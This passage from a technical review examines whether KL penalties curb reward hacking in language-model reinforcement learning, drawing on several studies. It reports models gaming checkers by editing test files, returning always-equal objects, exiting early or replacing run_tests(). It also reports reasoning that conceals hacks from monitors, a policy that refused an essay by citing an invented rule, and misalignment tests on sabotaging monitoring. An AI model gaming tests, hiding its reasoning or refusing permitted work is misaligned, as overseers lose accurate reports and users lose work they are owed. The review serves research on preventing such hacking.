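The unpenalized 0.5-billion-parameter run is also hard to explain if the penalty only slows training. Its early-stopped policy was no better than the reference, but the run should have passed through the same good policies as the penalized run before getting worse. It may have passed them too quickly for the early-stopping check to catch, in which case a lower learning rate would have produced the same benefit as the penalty. Otherwise, the penalty must have changed the direction in which the policy moved.

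The same paper reports a much larger difference in another comparison, but that comparison is weaker evidence. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge received the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy. After training, it scored 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one at $\beta = 0.05$. A half-billion-parameter policy scored 20.7% without a penalty and 24.2% with one.

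In the unpenalized runs, policies fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. A penalty clearly helped here, but the accuracies were measured at the end of training. In the plotted half-billion-parameter example, true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, so stopping at the peak would have avoided much of the damage. The 1.5-billion-parameter result also comes from a single run. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty didn't help. It lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% for the smaller model and left it almost unchanged for the larger one (72.9% and 72.4%).

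### Moving the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy partway through training, which returns the KL divergence to zero. Earlier researchers introduced resets because the KL term can grow until it outweighs the reward. If that were the only benefit, developers could use a smaller $\beta$ instead.

The formula for the best penalized policy seems to confirm this. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first round produces $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second round treats $\pi_1$ as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again. After $k$ rounds,

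$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a single run with penalty strength $\beta/k$. On the Bayesian reading, resets count the same evidence $k$ times.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open language models, using an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, they compared a fixed penalty at $\beta = 0.06$ with resetting the reference every 200 steps at $\beta = 0.3$, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. After 1,200 steps the two policies had fairly similar proxy rewards, but the one trained with resets had a much higher gold score, which no fixed $\beta$ matched. Lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ while keeping the original reference, which gives the same sequence of optima as the resets, did better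 than a constant $\beta$ but worse than resets.

In their explanation, the reward rises quickly at the start of each round and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's own responses. A reset then keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is more accurate, whereas a weaker penalty toward the original reference lets it leave. Longer rounds gave better results for the same total of 1,500 steps, as this explanation predicts.

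On the summarization task, resets raised win rates in three of four setups (from 62.2% to 78.1%, from 68.5% to 76.4% and from 54.1% to 70.2%) and left the fourth almost unchanged (82.5% and 82.0%). On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly worse than the fixed penalty at 1.5 billion parameters and clearly worse at 3 billion. They hardly changed DPO's results. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors resets could help avoid.

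The summarization results fit neither main account of the penalty well. Resets remove the limit on total movement from the starting model, so their advantage can't come from staying close to that model, which is how the simplest trust-region account would explain it. Two methods with the same theoretical optimum and similar proxy reward also reached different true rewards, so how training applies a penalty matters as well as where training stops.

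### Penalizing steep gradients

If flat regions are where the reward model is accurate, training can aim for them directly. Gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with one on the size of the policy's gradient. Let $\phi$ be the network's weights and $J(\phi)$ the mean proxy reward. Training then maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength.

Near a peak with curvature $a$, moving the weights a distance $\delta$ from the top lowers $J$ by about $\frac{1}{2}a\delta^2$. The gradient there has size $a\delta$, so the penalty is $\gamma a^2\delta^2$. A peak ten times sharper therefore has a penalty 100 times larger at the same distance. The penalty is zero at the top of either peak, but noise in sampled gradients keeps the policy from staying there.

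The argument linking flatness to accuracy assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. Suppose two nearly identical responses can differ by at most 0.2 points in true reward, but their proxy scores differ by 3. The reward model then predicts that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring one at least 95% of the time, when they would actually prefer it at most 55% of the time. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that implies an excess reward-model loss of at least 0.32 on each such pair. A policy at a flat peak rarely produces such pairs, so this source of error is smaller.

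Applying the penalty requires computing the gradient, moving the weights a small distance along it, and computing the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how the penalty changes with the weights. In one setup, the extra computation raised the time for a policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularization had the highest win rate at every size on AlpacaFarm. Across the three 1.5-billion-parameter pipelines, it beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points, a margin that varied much less than the raw win rates. On GSM8K with a judge, it reached 41.0% and 67.8% for the two policy sizes, against 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. That comparison somewhat favors gradient regularization, since Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for it but don't mention trying a second one for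 the KL penalty.

Gradient regularization also beat the alternatives when a program checked the answers, with 56.2% and 75.7%. In this setup a correct answer was worth up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3. The smaller unregularized model prioritized formatting over mathematics, while gradient regularization produced better answers with slightly less formatting reward. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training without regularization kept improving results on the easiest fifth of questions after step 250 but worsened them on the harder ones, a pattern that gradient regularization mostly avoided. Ackermann and colleagues call this pattern reward hacking too, although the answers rewarded as correct were in fact correct.

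The theory has large gaps when applied to language. It assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, and it needs a measure of distance between responses. It also assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, but changing one digit in a solution can take that reward from full marks to zero. More importantly, the argument covers only errors that form sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could favor a flat region where the reward is wrong and even cause reward hacking there. They didn't observe this, but it seems plausible with a reward model that adds a little reward for every extra sentence, since its error is a gentle slope.

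They also found that the gradient grew as the judge hacking began, so developers could use this growth as a warning without needing true rewards. The warning would fail for the same gentle errors.

### Correcting the score or the update

Two other methods try to discount unreliable scores, which a KL penalty can't identify.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues add a stage called pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) between training the reward model and training the policy. The reference policy generates 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model scores them. The next update lowers the score of the highest-scoring response relative to an ordinary response from the reference policy, while keeping the reward model accurate on the labeled comparisons. High scores should therefore remain only where the labels support them.

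They then trained 1-billion-parameter policies with PPO to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the share of each policy's summaries that a 32-billion-parameter judge preferred to human-written ones, with the KL divergence from the reference in parentheses.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

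The bottom row supports the claim that a better reward model can make the penalty unnecessary. A policy can also move 114 nats from the reference without losing quality, so a large divergence alone is not evidence of hacking. But the best result without a penalty is only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a penalty, which is too little to show that correcting the reward works better. The advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with 98.3% positive sentiment against 91.8%. The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (2025), adds that PET largely removed the reward model's bias toward long responses.

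None of this shows whether the penalty improves true quality or only slows training, though. The collapse to 7.2% came from a run that ended 192.6 nats from the reference policy, and Xu and colleagues don't report how good the trained policy was at its peak.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts how much each response counts in training. The adjustment depends on how small a change to the reward model would reverse the sign of the response's advantage, so that training lowered its probability instead of raising it. The last layer of a reward model computes a score from a list of internal features. If $A$ is a response's advantage and $d$ is the distance between its features and the group's average, the smallest change to that layer's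 weights that reverses the sign is $\Delta = |A|/d$. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold it sets from the values of $\Delta$ in the batch.

Suppose one response has an advantage of 2 and a feature distance of 4, and another has an advantage of 1 and a distance of 1. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 1. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the method shrinks the advantages to 0.4 and 0.6, so training now reinforces the higher-scoring response less. If the first response's distance were 6, its advantage would become −0.4 and training would make it less likely. An unusual response therefore needs a larger initial advantage to get the same reinforcement. This is close to the safeguard against extreme scores that the Bayesian formula lacks.

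On Reddit summaries, ordinary GRPO with $\beta = 0.01$ reached its peak gold score at a KL divergence of around 100 nats and then declined, so the penalty was too weak to prevent over-optimization. SignCert-PO with the same $\beta$ ended with a higher gold score than that peak, so even stopping the ordinary run at its best point would not have matched it. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was trained on the fewest comparisons (116,000).

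But $\beta = 0.01$ is a light penalty for this task. Ackermann and colleagues searched values between 0.03 and 0.10 for a similar summarization setup with Pythia policies, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. SignCert-PO also does not replace the penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$ it collapsed along with ordinary GRPO, and Ono and colleagues describe SignCert-PO and the penalty as complementary.

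### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Experiment | Policy size | $\beta$ | Checkpoint | True reward | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8B | 0 to 0.1 | Whole run, up to 1,200 steps | gpt-oss-120b | Similar hacking at every $\beta$ |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | 0.5B to 3B | 0; 0.03 to 0.15 | Early stopping | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gain of 4 to 9 points |
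| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K with a judge | 0.5B and 1.5B | 0 and 0.05 | End of training | Correct answers | Gain of 3.5 and 53.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues, ordinary reward | 1B | Off or on | End of training | 32B judge | Gain of 33 points |
| Xu and colleagues, pessimistic reward | 1B | Off or on | End of training | 32B judge | Loss of 4.8 points |

The choice of when to stop training explains the largest gains. The gains of 33 and 53.6 points compare a run with the penalty to one that has already collapsed, and anything that slowed training would produce them. AlpacaFarm is the only row in the table that compares runs with early stopping, and its gains are much smaller. The penalty also doesn't always help, since a larger $\beta$ lowered win scores in the ODIN experiments on length hacking.

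The same penalty could work in a short training run and fail in a longer one. If the penalty slows an exploit but subtracts less reward than the exploit gains, a run of 500 steps may end before the exploit spreads, while one of 1,200 steps may not. Some exploits also take a long time to find. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring, the policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then found a strategy that received nearly the maximum score.

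The values of $\beta$ aren't comparable either. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their $\beta$ is in points of reward per nat. Liu and colleagues' $\beta$ is in standard deviations per nat. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a $\beta$ of 0.1 in these units equals 0.02 points per nat, and less if the scores are more alike.

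The source of each judge's training data may be a more important difference. Ackermann and colleagues labeled responses from the reference policy, so staying near the reference meant staying near the reward model's data. Liu and colleagues trained their judges only on responses from a pool of other models, so a penalty toward Llama-3.1-8B holds the policy near a model whose responses may not have been in the training data. Under the trust-region account, the penalty should help in the first case, but there is no reason to expect it to help in the second. The results roughly fit this pattern. However, nobody has varied this factor alone, and the two setups also differ in model size and algorithm.

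The stand-ins for true reward can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues' policy, trained with a reasoning judge, learned to refuse requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it cited an invented platform rule against writing text, marked the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal. The researchers found the same approach in more than 100 responses they inspected. gpt-oss-120b gave it high scores, even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. The policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A KL penalty strong enough to block this strategy would have lowered the gold score and looked harmful.

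As in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a judge's accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide to the resulting policy. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behind the refusals had an agreement score of 85.9, and it produced policies that received undeservedly high scores from the gold standard. The 14-billion-parameter judge in the penalty sweep had an agreement score of 87.8, but its policies received low scores from the gold standard.

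### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could mostly settle whether the penalty improves true quality or only slows training by training one reference policy against one reward model at perhaps six penalty strengths, from zero to a value that barely lets the policy change. They would save a checkpoint at regular intervals of KL divergence, say every 2 nats, so that they wouldn't miss the peak in true reward when the policy changes quickly. All runs would continue well past the point where true reward starts to fall. Unpenalized runs at lower learning rates would show whether slower training alone has the same effect.

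People should judge the responses, or at least several models not used in training. To keep lucky checkpoints from skewing the results, researchers would choose each run's best checkpoint on half of the test prompts and compare runs on the other half. Because reward models vary so much, they would also repeat the pipeline several times and compare penalty strengths within each repeat. On AlpacaFarm, win rates with the KL penalty spanned 13.4 points across repeats, while the lead of gradient regularization over the KL penalty varied by only 1.6 points.

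If the penalized and unpenalized curves coincide and peak at the same height, that would support the brake account. Higher penalized curves at the same divergence would show that the penalty steers the policy. Repeating the runs with a reward model trained on other models' responses would test the trust-region explanation, which predicts that much of the benefit would disappear. If the quality of strongly penalized policies declines after only a few nats, Liu and colleagues' pessimism is justified and the penalty isn't even a reliable brake.

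A small model is enough for all of this. Ackermann and colleagues' penalized runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 20 to 41 minutes on eight GPUs before early stopping. Testing six penalty strengths, with five repeats of each, would take 30 runs. Even at two hours per run, they would finish in two and a half days.

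## What the penalty does when the reward is a test or a verifier

The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when a program supplies the reward, because a program that compares a final answer with the known one doesn't reward length or confident phrasing. In Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs with a program checking answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy. But programs can also accept wrong answers, and a policy can learn to produce them.

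### Wrong answers that pass

A wrong answer that the checker accepts is a false positive. Checks on code are especially prone to false positives because a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests omit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes another case, in which a model should infer a general rule from labeled examples. Models trained with RLVR often skip the rule and list each example's label, which is enough to pass if the checker covers only those labels. An agent that can write to the test files can pass more directly by changing the tests.

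Some programmed rewards are easier to hack than others. A checker that compares the final answer with a known integer has few false positives, although a policy can still reach the right integer by invalid reasoning. By contrast, most of the original TMax tasks had checkers that would accept incomplete work.

A pass-or-fail reward rules out extreme scores, but it gives a hack that passes the same score as a genuine solution. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty therefore keeps the relative probability of the two the same as in the reference policy. On each prompt, the share of accepted answers that are hacks should stay where it was before training.

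### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested that prediction on a transformer with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer to every prompt at every training step. Each of the 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits between 2 and 9, and the model can answer with any of 100 two-digit strings.

The model was first trained on a mixture of correct answers, random strings and deliberately chosen wrong answers, which made up 3% of the mixture. After this training, it gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time. Its hack share, the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged 12.8%.

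For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong string, so its false-positive rate was always one in 99. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from a different one for every prompt to a single string, say "97", that the checker accepted for all 64 problems.

The hack share changed from its starting level during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The table shows the average change over ten runs, in percentage points.

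| Training method | Each wrong string accepted on one prompt | One wrong string accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate chosen for each run | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient ascent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

In the first row, accuracy reached 97.4% when each prompt had its own wrong string and 84.0% when all prompts shared one. The small increase in hack share in that row is not reliable, because one run ended at 56% while the median run ended at 11%, slightly below the start. The other rows show clear increases. With plain gradient ascent, the policy ended up giving the shared wrong answer to every problem, and its accuracy fell to zero.

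The results in the left-hand column depend on the learning rate. At the two highest rates with Adam, a standard optimizer, the hack share rose even when each wrong string worked on only one prompt. But at every learning rate where training converged, hacks still ended up more common when more prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

### How one prompt's reward changes another prompt's answers

The model uses the same weights for all 64 prompts, so an update that makes "97" more or less likely on one prompt usually does the same on others.

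Let $V$ be the share of the policy's answers that pass, which we assume is the same on every prompt. An accepted answer has an advantage of $1-V$, because it scores 1 when the average is $V$, and a rejected answer has an advantage of $-V$. Apart from effects of other answers, the change in the log-probability of a wrong string $h$ on a given prompt is proportional to

$$\sum_{x'} k(x')\,\pi(h\mid x')\,\big(r(x',h)-V\big).$$

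The sum runs over all prompts $x'$, and $r(x',h)$ is 1 if the checker accepts $h$ on $x'$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $k(x')$ measures how strongly an update to $h$ on $x'$ affects $h$ on the given prompt.

Suppose $k$ and the probability of $h$ are the same everywhere, and half of all answers pass. If $h$ passes on 16 prompts, they contribute $16 \times 0.5 = 8$ upward, and the other 48 contribute 24 downward. If it passes on 48, they contribute 24 upward and the other 16 contribute 8 downward, so $h$ becomes more common. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, those 48 prompts contribute only 4.8 upward, and the 16 where $h$ fails contribute 14.4 downward. A wrong answer can therefore spread early in training and decline later. If it passes on every prompt, no term in the sum lowers its probability.

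In general, $h$ becomes more likely when the prompts where the checker accepts it have a share of the total weight $k(x')\,\pi(h\mid x')$ that is greater than the pass rate. If a model makes a mistake mainly on prompts where the checker accepts it, the other prompts do little to correct it. In a variant where the starting model gave the wrong string about equally often on every prompt, training suppressed the string unless the checker accepted it on all of them.

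The best test of this explanation gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, and the link between the hack share and the number of accepting prompts almost disappeared. When all prompts accepted the same wrong string, the copies' hack share fell by 9.0 points and their accuracy reached 95.9%. The formula predicted the direction of the cross-prompt effect correctly in 93% of cases when averaged over prompts, but in only 70% for individual prompts. The effects it omits are about as large as those it includes.

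### What a strong penalty restored

Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty in the case where each wrong string worked on one prompt. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought the hack share back to its starting level, as the formula for the best penalized policy predicts, but also cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

The same formula accounts for the loss of accuracy. At $\beta = 0.3$, it multiplies the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. If the starting model gets a problem right 10.6% of the time and gives the accepted wrong string 3.9% of the time, the best penalized policy gets it right 60% of the time, gives the wrong string 22% of the time, and fails the check the rest of the time. Over the whole range of problems the starting model was trained to reproduce, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 82%, with hacks making up 11% of answers and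 failures 7%.

A weaker penalty would remove the failures but not the hacks, which are wrong answers that are accepted. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best penalized policy's accuracy approaches 87.2%, because 12.8% of its accepted answers are still wrong. Unpenalized training did better because training on prompts where a wrong string was rejected also made that string less common on the one prompt where it was accepted. The penalty canceled this benefit. When the same wrong string is accepted on most prompts, the penalty's pull toward the reference policy should help, because it keeps the share of hacks below what training would otherwise reach.

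These results don't transfer directly to language models. The researchers planted the wrong answers, and a shared mistake in their setup is always the same two-digit string. In a language model, a shared mistake would more likely be a habit, such as editing the test file, that produces different text each time. A $\beta$ of 0.3 for a reward between 0 and 1 is also much larger than in most RLVR runs. With a much weaker penalty, training would probably end closer to the unpenalized result, whether that was better or worse than the reference.

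The experiment also shows that two repairs to a checker can remove the same number of errors but affect accuracy differently. Li and colleagues started from a model in which the checker accepted two wrong strings for each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one separate for each. They compared two repairs that each removed 64 false positives. Removing the shared string led to 98.7% accuracy, against 90.9% for removing the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

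### A limit on distance cannot choose a direction

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a broader limit on what a KL penalty can do. Suppose the checker accepts answers A and B, but only one is right. Training produces the same samples, scores and gradients whichever one it is, so any adjustment computed from them is also the same. An adjustment that makes B less common reduces hacking if B is wrong, but reduces correct answers if B is right. No such method can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This includes regularization, which uses only the policy and the checker.

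Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 45% of the time, passes the check by hacking 5% of the time and fails it 50% of the time. Training could produce a policy that is correct 42% of the time and hacks 18% of the time, which raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% while lowering accuracy. It could also produce a policy that is correct 68% of the time and still hacks only 5% of the time. If each policy keeps the reference's proportions within each kind of answer, both have a KL divergence of about 0.11 nats from the reference. The penalty is therefore about the same for both, and the second policy scores higher on the penalized objective only because its pass rate is higher, at 73%.

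The paper also gives the condition for training to move in the bad direction. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $q$ the share of passing answers that are hacks, so that accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Accuracy falls when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as hacks replace honest answers among those that pass, and the right side is the accuracy gained because more answers pass. Hacks also contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so a larger share can make further growth more likely.

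The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of right and wrong. A penalty can still help, because developers often know something that the training record doesn't contain. If they know that the starting model almost never edits tests, for example, they have a reason to keep the trained model close to it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes another source of knowledge, audits that reveal whether some accepted answers are correct. In its language-model experiment, a correction based on audits reversed a decline in accuracy.

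### Penalized models that hacked without mentioning it

The UK AI Security Institute has the most direct evidence on KL penalties and hacking in larger coding models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The environment had three flaws that Anthropic researchers had studied earlier. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. The instructions described and prohibited these hacks.

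Training used DAPO, with a KL penalty added in some runs. Passing the tests earned 4 points and correct formatting earned 1. The researchers tried $\beta$ at 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on all four models, and also 0.1 on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. All four learned to hack for most values of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ made them learn faster, as the brake account predicts. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked at similar rates with $\beta$ at 0 and at 0.02.

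These penalties were too weak to outweigh the reward. DAPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a hack that passes when everything else fails has a lead of at least 2, as in the previous section. At $\beta = 0.02$, the log-odds of hacking would have to rise by 100 nats before the penalty stopped the increase. The policy could also gain little from solving problems without hacking, because the researchers had chosen problems so difficult that the models solved fewer than 2% of them.

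The penalty changed what the models wrote before their answers. At $\beta = 0$, the 32-billion-parameter model usually described the hack in its reasoning and then used it. At $\beta = 0.02$, it more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then submitted a hack anyway. The researchers call this reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't match the output.

The first comparison used very few runs. *Preliminary investigation* (2026), a follow-up by the same UK AISI researchers, repeated it with three random seeds and found less faithful reasoning with the penalty each time. For another model, Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The penalty had this effect even though it made up only 2% to 3% of the total loss.

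The most likely explanation is that the policy can carry out these hacks without writing any reasoning about them. Suppose that describing a hack makes the reasoning 20 nats less probable under the reference. At $\beta = 0.02$, omitting the description reduces the penalty by 0.4 units, and the policy loses no reward if the hack still passes the tests. Omitting the hack itself would lower the reward by at least 2 units. Training with the penalty therefore removes the description but not the hack.

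Two observations support this. A reader of the first study deleted the reasoning from a released model's outputs and had the model continue from there, and it still hacked in all 20 samples. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the final code and not to the reasoning, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved. The remaining half must have another cause, perhaps the model's existing habit of writing about honest solutions.

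Golechha and colleagues also tested whether learning to hack made the models misbehave elsewhere, for example by framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the misalignment rate averaged over several such tests was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at $\beta = 0.02$. For the 32-billion-parameter model with one style of hint, the average was 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% at $\beta = 0.1$.

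The follow-up suggests that the faithfulness of the models' reasoning, rather than the penalty itself, explains the difference in wider harm in the second comparison. Models that hacked with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of those with unfaithful reasoning. The higher rate also appeared in a model trained with the KL penalty and a small extra penalty for unfaithful reasoning, so staying near the reference didn't by itself keep misalignment low. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons openly about hacking may learn a more general lesson from it. They also warn that misalignment may be harder to detect when a model doesn't state its goals.

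UK AISI doesn't know whether leading developers use KL penalties in this kind of training. The three hacks were also simple and worked on every problem, whereas a policy might need to keep its reasoning to carry out a hack that requires careful planning. But for simple hacks, a weak penalty may be worse than none, because it doesn't stop the hacking and it removes the evidence a monitor would look for.

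### A hack that started out rare

The UK AISI models could read about the hacks in their instructions, but *Steering RL Training* (2025), by Wong, Engels and Nanda, studied a hack that the model had to find on its own. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer, but not that the model could replace this function with its own.

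Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, when the runs ended, the models hacked in about 79% of test answers. In another 14%, they gave a correct solution but also wrote their own evaluation function. Some functions returned without checking anything, while others tested only cases whose answers the model had written into its code. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time.

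The experiment didn't compare different KL coefficients, so we can't tell from it how much a penalty would have slowed the hack. But we can estimate how strong a penalty would have to be to hold hacking at 10% on problems the model can't solve honestly. Going from 0.09% to 10% raises the log-odds of hacking by 4.8 nats. When 10% of a group's answers pass by hacking and the rest fail, GRPO's normalization makes the hacks' advantage 3.3 higher than the failures'. The penalty would therefore need a $\beta$ of about 3.3/4.8, or 0.69, which is about 35 times the 0.02 in the UK AISI runs.

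Subtracting reward for hacking was much more effective than the KL penalty. When a perfect monitor flagged hacks during training and the researchers took away the points for passing, hacking stayed near 0% and the models solved more problems than those trained in an environment without the flaw. A monitor that used the model's internal activations, and was right only about 80% of the time, also reduced hacking to 0%. Unlike a KL penalty, this kind of penalty requires developers to recognize the hack.

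### A starting model that has seen hacking

A rare hack can become more common before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model could edit both its solution file and the file containing the checking code. It could therefore earn the reward without solving the puzzle by changing the target number or making the checking function always return True. The researchers measured true success by checking each answer against the original puzzle.

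The researchers first applied GRPO directly to eight models. Two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before training them with GRPO. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, a common way to clean such data, but about 1.2% of these were hacks. The fine-tuned models still hacked close to 0% of the time when GRPO began, but two that had not learned to hack before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, came to hack 80% to 90% of the time during training. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the time.

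Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly hacked at all, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. To see whether the amount of contamination mattered, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20%. Hacking started latest with 5% contamination, and in two of the models it also leveled off lower. In the third, it eventually reached about 80% at every level of contamination.

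The examples also seem to have affected which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checking function, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller Qwen model that learned to hack without examples always changed the puzzle instead, usually by setting the target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues did not vary a KL penalty, so applying their results to one is an inference. If the fine-tuned model is the reference and hacks 1.2% of the time, a policy that always hacks, in the same ways as the reference, has a divergence from it of $\log(1/0.012)$, or 4.4 nats. If the reference hacks one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.44 and 1.38 points. When passing is worth 1 point and the policy can't solve the problem honestly, always hacking scores higher than always failing in the first case but not in the second.

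The average rate also understates the risk of hacking on hard problems. The researchers observed that o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so a model that imitates it should hack most on problems it can rarely solve honestly.

Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data worked better than trying to contain them later. After filtering, Qwen2.5-7B hacked close to 0% of the time throughout the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of puzzles, the most of any method compared. A developer who used a KL penalty would then also have a reference model that hadn't been trained on hacks. But filtering doesn't always prevent hacking, since two of the eight models learned to hack without seeing any examples.

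### When a penalty helps

Whether a penalty helps depends largely on how often the reference solves each problem honestly and how often it hacks. The table gives the hacking rate of the best penalized policy for five made-up references, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

| Reference: honest | Reference: hack | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
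| 2% | 2% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 2.2% | 100% |
| 0% | 0.09% | 2.5% | 95% | 100% |
| 0% | 1.2% | 25% | 99.6% | 100% |

A penalty helps most in the top row, where the reference solves the problem far more often than it hacks and even a weak penalty preserves that ratio. In the second row, half of all passing answers are hacks at every $\beta$, so the penalty preserves the fault. If other prompts would have corrected the fault, as in Li and colleagues' first case, the penalty makes the result worse than it would be without one.

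The bottom three rows cover problems the reference can't solve, so every answer that passes is a hack. A strong penalty keeps hacking rare if the reference hacks rarely enough, but a penalty of $\beta = 0.02$ does almost nothing, whether the reference hacks once in a million answers or once in 80. The UK AISI runs are close to this case. Real training may not reach these optima, and a short run could end before a rare hack appears.

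Developers can estimate which row applies by sampling the reference before training and inspecting the answers that pass. Problems that the reference rarely solves deserve the most attention, because an average over all problems could resemble the top row even if the model hacks on every hard problem after training.

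## How the form of the penalty changes what it prevents

Two studies can report the same KL penalty, for example with $\beta = 0.05$, but train their policies on different objectives. The software may change $\beta$ during training, or apply the penalty in a way that pulls the policy in a different direction than the formula implies. Some methods penalize only certain tokens or outputs. Most experiments on these choices measured accuracy or stability, but a few measured hacking.

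### A fixed coefficient or a fixed distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, $D^*$, and let a controller adjust $\beta$. If the divergence at update $t$ is $D_t$, the relative error is $(D_t - D^*)/D^*$. The controller limits this to between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives $e_t$, and sets

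$$\beta_{t+1} = \left(1 + \frac{e_t}{10}\right)\beta_t.$$

Suppose the target is 8 nats, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the current divergence is 10 nats. The relative error is $2/8 = 0.25$, which the limit reduces to 0.2. The new $\beta$ is $0.1 \times 1.02 = 0.102$. If the divergence were 7 nats instead, the error would be −0.125 and $\beta$ would fall to 0.09875.

The controller reacts slowly. $\beta$ can change by at most 2% per update, so it needs at least 35 updates to double. The single-token exploit in the earlier clipping example could take over in 38 batches, and if the controller updates once per batch, $\beta$ will only have about doubled by then. But unlike a fixed $\beta$, it will keep rising until the policy moves back toward the target.

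Unlike an upper limit, a KL target also causes the controller to lower $\beta$ when the policy settles below the target, for example at 5 nats. $\beta$ keeps falling until the policy moves further from the reference, even if exploits are the only way left to gain reward.

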